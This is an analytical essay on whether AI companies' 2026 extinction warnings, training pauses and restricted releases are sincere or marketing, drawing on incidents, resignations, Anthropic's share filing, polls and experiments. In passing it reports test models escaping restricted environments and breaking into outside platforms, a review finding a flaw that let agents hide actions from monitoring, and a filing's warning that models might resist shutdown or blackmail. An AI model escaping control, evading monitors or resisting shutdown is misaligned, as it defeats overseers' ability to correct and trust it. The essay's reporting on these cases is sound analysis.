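On November 17 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in ChatGPT Work, in its coding tool Codex and to outside developers, at a price per token 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's (Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI claimed that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, for less than a third of the cost, and that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points. Fable's score excludes nine tasks that a fallback model answered, so the second comparison is less exact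 than it looks. If OpenAI's claims are roughly right, the cancelled release did it little lasting commercial harm. But the company could not have been sure of that in September, and what it expected then is better evidence of its motives than the outcome.

### Pausing before and after an incident

A company whose models have just broken into another company's systems has many reasons to pause training. It needs to repair its defences, its lawyers will worry about a repeat, and regulators are watching. If 90% of concerned labs and 60% of unconcerned ones would pause in that position, an observer who starts at even odds should be only 60% confident that a lab that pauses is concerned. If 30% of concerned labs and 5% of unconcerned ones would hold a model back because of a test result alone, the same observer should be 86% confident after seeing a lab do so.

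Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed incidents. The August pause of work on Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra followed test results, so they are more informative. But these decisions were still partly connected to the incidents, because by then OpenAI knew that another escape would bring far more criticism than the first. The company might have treated the same results differently a year earlier.

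Like OpenAI, Anthropic paused some of its training that summer. According to Bloomberg, both companies had reported incidents in which test versions of their models accessed outside platforms. In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

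Halting the evaluations did not directly reduce Anthropic's sales, but the company learned less about its models' hacking skills during that time. Anthropic probably gave up more by pausing training. That pause lasted longer than OpenAI's two-week pause but covered only the riskier environments, and without figures for the computing time involved, outsiders cannot tell which company gave up more. By September, both companies' leaders were calling for the whole industry to slow down, and the pauses show that they would accept at least a short delay of their own.

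### Whether outsiders could verify a pause

OpenAI resumed training on October 1, three days after confirming that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but did not say so publicly until October 23. For three weeks, anyone relying on its public statements could have believed that training was still paused.

During the pause, OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to try to escape their restricted environments, and it had fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It also cut the models off from the internet during training. The October announcement was partly an advertisement, since OpenAI used it to disclose that its agents had found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

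METR and Redwood Research provided the closest thing to an outside check. On October 22 they reported that their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The review concerned the strength of OpenAI's safeguards and would not have shown whether any particular training run had stopped.

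A pause in training is hard to verify from outside. A data centre may use about as much electricity training a new model as it does answering customers or testing safeguards. OpenAI also paused only some of its training, so activity in its data centres would not have contradicted its statements. An outright lie is less likely because employees would know about it and one of them might talk. That risk is less of a deterrent to vague claims, because an employee who saw a training run continue could not be sure that the pause covered it.

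An auditor with enough access could check more reliably whether a company had paused training. Training runs produce dated logs and saved copies of the model, so a real pause should leave a gap in these records. The auditor would need records from every data centre the company uses, including rented ones, because the company could otherwise move a run elsewhere. The auditor would also need a list, made when the pause began, of which runs had to stop and the conditions for restarting them.

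## What insiders' conduct and commercial incentives show about motive

Who profits when a lab sounds alarmed, and what insiders give up to raise the alarm, are better evidence of motive than training logs, which can show that a company stopped a run but not why. People argued publicly about both in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes his post on X, in which he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

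### Why sounding dangerous can pay

Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still sell the product. He argues that companies seeking trillion-dollar share listings need to be selling extraordinarily powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could wipe out civilisation. He considers the warnings of Coxon and of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

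Serazio also studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The examples he gives show AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. This evidence fits his argument awkwardly, because if danger sold subscriptions, some of it should appear in the advertisements. But investors are a different audience from television viewers, and they may want to hear about power more than convenience.

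In The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson cites research going back to the 1940s in which people argued more persuasively when they admitted the weaknesses of their case. She also points out that some warnings go beyond the data. In January 2026 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, but in a survey of 6,000 executives published that March, 90% of businesses reported no effect on employment over the previous three years. Amodei could still be right, since the survey covers only past employment. If he is wrong, he could have been exaggerating for effect or mistaken.

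Another critic, a columnist in Mint, compares the warnings with the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, which showed the public how Facebook could influence voters. In the columnist's view, the scandal also showed advertisers how well Facebook could influence customers.

Some critics think talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* argues that the more people discuss what AI might one day decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do now. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* lists discrimination, privacy and labour rights among the neglected subjects. To test this, someone would have to check whether coverage of those subjects, or legislation on them, fell as coverage of extinction rose. The Contrarian acknowledges that the latest alarm has led more lawmakers to talk seriously about regulation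 and prompted new action by states and cities.

The regulatory-capture argument is that large companies want rules their smaller competitors cannot afford. The conservative broadcaster Erick Erickson claims in *The Resurgent Doomers* that Anthropic wants Washington to freeze its competitors in place before Meta's freely available models catch up. The mechanism is plausible. If a new rule required every developer to spend $10 million a year on audits, that would be 10% of revenue for a start-up with $100 million in annual revenue, but only about 0.03% of the $35 billion that Anthropic took in over the 12 months to September 2026.

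Whether a rule shields large AI companies from smaller competitors depends on its wording. California's SB 53 imposes fewer requirements on smaller developers, so more of the burden falls on the companies accused of wanting it. A licence that every developer needed before training a model would fit the accusation much better. If a company lobbied for such a licence and opposed exemptions for small developers, critics would have good evidence of regulatory capture.

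Several of these critics do not think the warnings are fake. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* accuses Anthropic of wanting to control AI but describes most people who warn about it as "genuinely sincere". Notes from the Circus' *The Doomsday Moat* argues that AI companies have made extinction part of their pitch because they cannot deliver the returns they promised. But it also notes that the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about the danger in 2008, before any of these companies existed.

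### Researchers with nothing to sell

In the best-known reply, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls the accusations "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as concerned, that the companies' leaders were concerned before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first point, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted society to prioritize safety research more.

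The previous survey in the series, from 2023, produced a lower estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers' answers about the same outcome had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. With that median, fewer than half can have answered 10% or more. Alexander's "over half" may reflect researchers becoming more worried within a year, or it may come from a differently worded question, since the 2023 survey asked about extinction in several ways. A very worried minority pulled the 2023 mean well above the median.

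Even 5% is a high estimate for the end of humanity, and most of these researchers would gain little from a rise in Anthropic's share price. Other surveys also found widespread concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years under business as usual. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, so it could fall far short of extinction. The experts ranked competition between developers and the concentration of power among the five most severe dangers, and a company would be unlikely to use either in its marketing. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier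 development.

Alexander would need a matching survey of laboratory staff to show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders. The insider estimates that attract attention come from individuals who chose to speak, and the estimates vary widely. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

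Some of Alexander's outsiders also came from the industry. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, worked at Google until 2023, and others used to work at OpenAI or Anthropic. Not every independent expert agrees with them. Heidy Khlaaf, who also criticised Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable "to avoid the nature of religious arguments" (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

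The surveys are still good evidence that companies did not invent the concern. They are weaker evidence about whether a company exaggerates it, because a lab could publicise a fear that many academics share whenever that suits its business.

### What Amodei said before Anthropic existed

Alexander writes that company leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. His earliest example is a discussion on October 27, 2013, between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Amodei was then a biophysicist at Stanford with no AI product to promote.

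But Amodei spoke largely as a sceptic. According to the summary MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky described an AI that tries to maximise the number of smiling faces and ends up covering the universe with them. Amodei and another participant found that kind of failure implausible, and thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answers questions. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Amodei says he is "skeptical" that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because people could not tell exactly what was going on inside it. The discussion shows that he took the subject seriously long before he could profit from it, but his present warnings are much graver.

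The evidence from 2017 is stronger. Amodei then worked at OpenAI, which was still a non-profit. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours careers podcast, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), he said he worked mainly on safety and hoped rival organisations could learn to cooperate as AI became more powerful. Alexander relays a New Yorker report that Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an ethics adviser that year. Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. By Hedley's account, OpenAI's Greg Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Hedley's plan came nine years before Anthropic's share sale, and it resembles Amodei's call in 2026 for laboratories to slow down together.

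*Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) reports that Amodei thought the most valuable safety research was also useful for solving the problems of the day. Someone who believes this will seldom have to choose between safety and a better product, so his decisions will seldom show which he cares about more.

Long-held concern also doesn't establish why an executive made a particular decision. One who has feared AI since 2017 may restrict a model in 2026 because his company is short of chips. His views may also have changed after years of running a company with investors and rivals.

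Events in 2026 give some support to Alexander's claim that the plots would be dumb. The government forced Anthropic to take two models offline for 19 days, after the company had spent months telling people how dangerous such models could be. After Coxon's resignation, members of Congress sought out Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who thinks companies should not build superhuman AI at all. He says about six of them came to one meeting with urgent questions (Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*). A company that wanted mild rules and a smooth share sale would not have planned these outcomes. But executives can misjudge a strategy, and a company might profit from a measured warning about hacking even if talk of extinction hurts it.

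### What employees gave up

Resignations are easier to interpret because the person who leaves bears the consequences. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although Alexander reports that this could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI released former staff from such agreements that May, after press reports about them, but Kokotajlo could not have counted on that when he refused. Someone who thought the danger was hype would have had little reason to risk $2 million for the right to discuss it. People sometimes leave because of a grudge or in the hope of becoming well known, but they can usually act on either motive without risking that much money.

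Alexander estimates that Coxon also probably gave up millions, though the amount would depend on how many of his shares he already owned outright. His testimony matters more than the money because outsiders rarely learn what executives say in private. He wrote that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately". He is only one witness and names no one, but he had no obvious reason to flatter companies he was accusing of "gambling with our lives".

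Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, Anthropic's leaders believe their own warnings and build the technology anyway, which supports their sincerity but reflects badly on their conduct. He thinks competition outweighs their fears, whereas critics who ask why anyone with such fears would run an AI company usually mean to suggest that the fears are fake.

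Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon but stayed at the company. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him as writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and reports that he put the chance above 10% within a decade. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that this was his personal view and that he considered the risk from present models low. An employee can therefore fear what AI may do in ten years and see little danger in the model his company is about to release. His fear would be a good reason for the company to study future systems, but it could not by itself explain restricting a current model.

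Mowshowitz sees another sign that the warnings are not marketing. Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, published interviews about extinction with current and former lab employees, most of them former. He writes that companies discourage current employees from discussing the subject, mainly through their culture but sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. A company that wanted to spread fear would let its staff talk. This is a good objection to the crudest version of the marketing theory, but companies also control who speaks about ordinary products, and one preparing to sell shares has extra reason to keep its message consistent.

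Few employees have left in protest. Alexander counts dozens across the industry, and even 50 would be fewer than 1% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees. The rest may be less worried, or they may believe they can do more good from inside, as Hubinger presumably does. They are also well paid and have shares to lose. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of what they believe, though Coxon's resignation is strong evidence of Coxon's own views.

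### The call to pace the frontier

Three days after Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was not unreasonable, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate the speed of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic promised to take only the first of these on its own. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and pledged to match Anthropic's promise on evaluators, while Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, posted "Dario is right".

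The promise about evaluators is the most informative because it does not depend on what rivals do and exposes the company to embarrassing findings. Its value depends on what the evaluators can see and whether they can publish what they find. METR's assessment, published in November, of how far AI has accelerated research at Anthropic is consistent with outsiders getting useful access.

A promise to slow down if everyone else does is much cheaper. Suppose a slowdown would cost a company $10 billion, and its managers think there is a 5% chance that all its rivals will agree to one. The promise would then cost an expected $500 million, or 0.05% of a trillion-dollar valuation, and a company unconcerned about risk might pay that for good publicity. A company near the front might even profit from a joint slowdown, because it would be harder for others to catch up. But a worried company would make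 the same offer if it thought that stopping alone would only let a less careful company take the lead.

Musk's endorsement did not commit his company to anything. He also has an unusual interest in Anthropic's growth, because his company supplies it with computing power. Anthropic has agreed to pay his company up to $120.5 billion under terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

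Such contracts also make it harder for Anthropic to slow down. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under agreements it cannot cancel. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, more than its revenue over the previous 12 months, though revenue is growing quickly. The contracts are an example of what CSET's report calls tying hands, but they commit Anthropic to growth rather than caution.

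Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI noticeably slowed its releases after the essay. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later and Fable 5.2 by November. OpenAI paused training in September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it acted after an incident and poor test results, and it resumed training within two weeks without waiting for its rivals.

### Extinction in a share prospectus

Anthropic had to describe its risks under stricter rules when it prepared to sell shares. Before a listing, an American company files a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue the company, its directors and its underwriters if the document contains a materially false statement or omits a material fact. The website The State of AI argued in September that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk with unusually few consequences, and that the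 filing would require its officers to sign a statement of what they believed.

Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation. Anthropic also acknowledged that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, an admission that competitors could use to win customers.

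The length of Anthropic's list of risk factors is weak evidence of concern. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in the risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, but the quantum-computing company Quantinuum had 50,400. Anthropic's list covers chip supplies, lawsuits and, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Amodei's reputation. Lawyers would rather include an unlikely risk than have an investor sue over its omission. After Hubinger's post, they could hardly have left out extinction, whatever the executives thought of his estimate.

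Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's prospectus closely, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic also made clear that it would not slow down alone, and wrote that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. It presented itself as a fairly normal company that takes unusual care. This counts against the claim that fear of extinction is its main pitch to investors, since the prospectus would have been the place to use it. But it also suggests that Anthropic's leaders are less willing to dwell on the danger when investors are listening.

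### Whether investors reward warnings

The timing of the warnings fits the critics' account, but it would look much the same if the warnings were sincere, because a company that raises money as often as Anthropic or OpenAI will nearly always have a deal coming up when it issues one. On June 1, eight weeks after it restricted Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. Amodei's essay came six weeks before the public filing.

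Share prices would be a better test. In an event study, economists compare how a company's shares move on the day of an announcement with the movement they would expect given the rest of the market. If warnings are good advertising, the shares should rise more than expected. The method is hard to apply here because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when they issued their main warnings. Google did, but its shares also reflect its advertising and cloud businesses. Labs also tend to announce a danger together with the impressive ability that causes it, so investors could be responding to either.

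Private valuations are even harder to interpret. OpenAI's rose from $852 billion to $1.25 trillion in 2026, a year of dire warnings but also of rapidly growing sales. Some investors may even count a reputation for caution against a company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that some investors could value Anthropic's shares less highly because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a public mission. A chief executive who wanted only to raise the share price might reasonably have stressed revenue and left catastrophic risks to the company's legal disclosures.

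## What opinion polls show about how the public reads the warnings

Pollsters can ask the public directly what it thinks of a warning, whereas investors' reaction to a warning is hard to separate from their reaction to the product. In September 2026 the polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for the news site Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could eventually kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% said such warnings were marketing meant to make AI products look more powerful or important.

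Most poll respondents know far less about executives' private beliefs than Coxon did, so their opinion is no evidence of whether the executives are sincere. Their opinion still matters because a lab gains trust from a warning only if people believe the warning.

### Who thinks the warnings are sincere

About half of respondents accepted AI leaders' warnings as sincere, outnumbering doubters by about two to one, and roughly a quarter gave neither answer. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, wrote that people who doubt the industry's sincerity "appear to be a loud minority" and that the public "is buying" what AI leaders say. Doubters were a minority, but only about half of the public believed the leaders were sincere. People can also believe AI is dangerous without relying on executives' warnings. In the same poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that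 AI would destroy humanity, so at least about 13% saw that risk without saying that the leaders who warn about it are sincere.

Public First began its interviews on September 13, the day after Amodei called for slower development and within days of Coxon's resignation, which involved personal sacrifice. The public might have been more suspicious in April, when the best-known warning concerned a model that Anthropic was offering to selected partners, but a single poll cannot show whether opinion changed.

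The poll's margin of error is 2.2 percentage points, so the share who suspect marketing is probably between 24% and 28%. That margin covers only chance variation in who was sampled. People who answer online surveys may also differ from those who don't, and pollsters can correct only for differences they know about, such as age or education.

Party loyalty might affect the answers, since President Trump has dismissed the warnings. The Express Tribune reports that 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk of extinction, compared with 60% of Trump voters. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% of each group thought extinction almost certain. Neither article breaks down the answers about sincerity by vote, so it's unclear whether Trump voters are more likely to suspect that the warnings are marketing.

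The question also presents two answers as alternatives, though both can be true. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, described executives' warnings as part fundraising, part self-justification, part audience engagement and probably a little ego. The same article says the warnings could also be honest. A respondent who thinks Amodei is both frightened and raising money has no obvious way to say so if the choice is between belief and marketing.

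Adding an option to a poll question can change the result a great deal. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose a pause. Less than two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options. Its *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. A "both" option in Public First's question about the warnings might have drawn people away from "sincere" as well as from "marketing".

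In addition, many people who judged "AI leaders" in September were probably judging a type of person rather than any executive whose conduct they had followed. In a January 2026 survey by Morning Consult for the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2026), 44% of respondents had no opinion of OpenAI's Sam Altman.

Some of these opinions are probably lightly held. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. People who expected extinction soon would presumably rank AI among their top issues. Those who called extinction likely but didn't may think it is far off, believe that voting can't prevent it, or have quickly answered a question they had rarely considered.

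### Believing the warning and distrusting the person

Far fewer people trust AI executives than think their warnings are sincere. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% had "not so much", for a total of 74%. Only 3% had a lot. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

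The two results imply that many people think the warnings are sincere but distrust the executives who give them. If half of the public holds the first opinion and 74% holds the second, the two groups add up to 124%, so at least 24% must hold both. Even if everyone who suspects marketing also distrusts the executives, that group makes up only 26 of the 74 points. At least roughly two-thirds of the people who distrust the executives therefore did not call the warnings marketing. These are estimates, because the figures come from separate polls about two weeks apart, but small errors in either poll would not change the conclusion.

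A person can believe that an executive is sincere and still not trust him, because trust also requires believing that he is competent and will put the public's safety ahead of profit. Coxon, for example, thought the leaders' fears were sincere but still accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. A sincere warning can even reduce trust, because an executive who says his product might kill everyone, and keeps building it, can no longer claim he didn't know the danger.

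A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, with a margin of error of three points, gives some support to this reading. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% of the 1,277 adults polled worried that companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. These respondents think the danger is real and the companies' response is inadequate, but this leaves open whether the companies are hiding their fears, exaggerating them or failing to act on them.

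State polls show a similar combination of fear and distrust. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) covers a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Between 60% and 65% in each state agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival, and the sponsors concluded that voters doubted whether the people building AI had voters' interests in mind. One of the sponsors, Guardrails Action, campaigns for strict regulation, so the sponsors' conclusion deserves more caution than the percentages.

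Distrust of technology executives is also older than the warnings of 2026. In an August 2023 poll, included in a list compiled by the consumer group Public Citizen, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework months later. Labs have presented their safety frameworks, cards and restricted releases to a public that was already suspicious, so little of that distrust can be a judgement on any one of them.

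An AI lab seems to gain little from convincing the public that it is worried. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. If companies were talking about extinction to become popular, it was not working, though it might still have impressed investors.

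Labs may not persuade many people of the danger by citing authority. In August, Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, tried an argument based on warnings about catastrophic risk and reported that the argument did not make a plausible case for concern. Respondents supported the six policies it tested whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

The public's main fear is also closer to the reason laboratories give for restricting models than to the extinction warnings. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because criminals might use it for hacking, which is an example of the more common fear.

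### Did opinion move after the announcements?

If restrictions and warnings had changed many minds, polls that repeat the same question might show it. Two of the longest series ask whether AI does more harm than good. Gallup (2026) asks about society, and Quinnipiac asks about people's daily lives. For a third survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,241 of them again in June and July.

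| Pollster | Opinion | Share who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025, 39% in 2026 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026, 53% in September 2026 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's effect on the US over ten years will be negative | 41.9% in February–March 2026, 39.5% in June–July 2026 |
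| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% in February–March 2026, 60.6% in June–July 2026 |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative effect on society | 36% in August 2026, 39% in September 2026 |

The figures are not comparable across rows. Gallup let respondents say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did so in 2026, which helps explain why Gallup's figure is so much lower than Quinnipiac's.

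The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* describes the increase in Quinnipiac's figure, which happened before April 2026. Over the next six months, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Coxon resigned, yet the figure hardly changed. The poll could still have missed a modest effect, because with two samples of about 1,200 people, a change of less than about five points could be chance. The question was also about daily life, so someone who has come to fear extinction might not change their answer.

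The Annenberg survey is better evidence because it re-interviewed the same people. Between its first and second interviews, Mythos Preview was restricted and Fable 5 was launched and withdrawn. Among people who answered both times, the share expecting a negative effect fell by 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3, so a large rise in pessimism is unlikely. The survey could detect a big change, since it found that opposition to local data centres rose by 12.5 points among the same people.

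Those announcements may have reached few people who were not already following AI. The share who said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in the first round and 76% in the second. The warnings could also have frightened some people while the models' abilities impressed others, leaving the average unchanged.

By September the news was more prominent, and 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed reports that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The share who thought AI was harming society was the highest since Reuters and Ipsos first asked in March, but only three points higher than in August. If the August sample was about the same size as September's, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time.

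Even if the rise had been larger, the polls could not show what caused it. Between the two polls, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a slogan about the "AGI era", Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction, and candidates in the midterm elections campaigned against data centres. A pollster could compare people who followed the calls for a slowdown with the 31% who did not say they had, but people who follow AI news may differ from others in age, education, politics and how worried they already were. To isolate the effect of a warning, researchers would need to show it to some people, chosen at random, and not to others.

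Earlier polls also make it doubtful that the 2026 warnings created the public's fear. The Star's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023 in which 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports an August 2025 poll in which 67% said AI would have consequences people could not ultimately control. Tangermann's *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (2026) reports that scepticism about AI in Pew Research Center polling had passed a symbolic threshold for the first time by August 2026. That was after the Hugging Face break-in but before Coxon and Amodei made their appeals.

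### Cards, restrictions and other audiences

These poll questions are about extinction warnings, trust in executives and AI in general. None covers what people think of a 200-page system card, or why they think Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public. Someone could believe that Amodei sincerely fears superhuman AI and still agree with Altman that the Mythos restriction was marketing.

The closest poll questions are about who should check a model before release. Gallup found that 72% wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests, while 16% would let each company write its own rules. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The institute favours regulation, but Gallup's results point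 the same way. A card in which a company reports its own tests against its own thresholds is unlikely to satisfy people who want outside checks, even if the company is frank. An evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute or METR might satisfy them more, though they may never have heard of either.

A pollster could explain in two sentences that a company has given a new model only to selected organisations because, the company says, the model is too good at hacking, and then ask respondents what they think the main reason is. The answers could include fear of misuse, publicity, a shortage of chips, a wish to please large customers, and more than one of these. Naming Anthropic or OpenAI to only half of the sample would show how much the answers depend on the company's reputation.

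Fear of AI is common outside the United States too. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, describes a Public First poll of more than 2,000 people in each of the UK, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States. Across these countries, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and between 45% and 51% wanted a pause. The report gives no results on whether people think the warnings are sincere. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that almost two-thirds of Australians thought AI was moving too fast in February 2026. About the same share of Americans, 64%, said so in an Associated Press-NORC poll in the autumn, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Australian survey came two months before Mythos Preview, so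 the restrictions on that model's release could not have caused its respondents' view.

National polls also provide almost no information about the people who use safety cards at work, because a sample of 1,200 adults will contain few corporate buyers and probably no heads of security at banks. These people could easily trust a lab's claims about hacking more than the public does, or much less.

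## What experiments show about warnings, admissions and trust

Unlike polls, experiments can isolate the effect of a warning. But no published experiment appears to have tested how an AI company's safety card, warning or restricted release affects how sincere people find the company, how powerful they think its model is or how reliable they consider its promises. So the evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on related questions about AI and older research on other products.

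The closest field test, in *What's documented in AI?* (2024), covered documentation in general. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and the researchers then compared the models' weekly downloads with those of similar models without such cards. The results did not settle whether the cards made a difference, and the researchers suspected that Thanksgiving had hidden some of the effect. Even a clear rise in downloads would not have shown that anyone cared about the safety sections, because developers also use model cards for instructions.

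Few people read system cards, and most who hear about them do so through the news. Journalists leave things out, as they did in headlines about GPT-2. An experiment on a particular kind of warning or admission is therefore relevant to system cards only if warnings or admissions of that kind reach the public.

### Headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common criticism that talk of extinction makes people forget present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five short news items about either existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the items differed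 in content but not in tone.

The items about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who read these items rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be due to chance.

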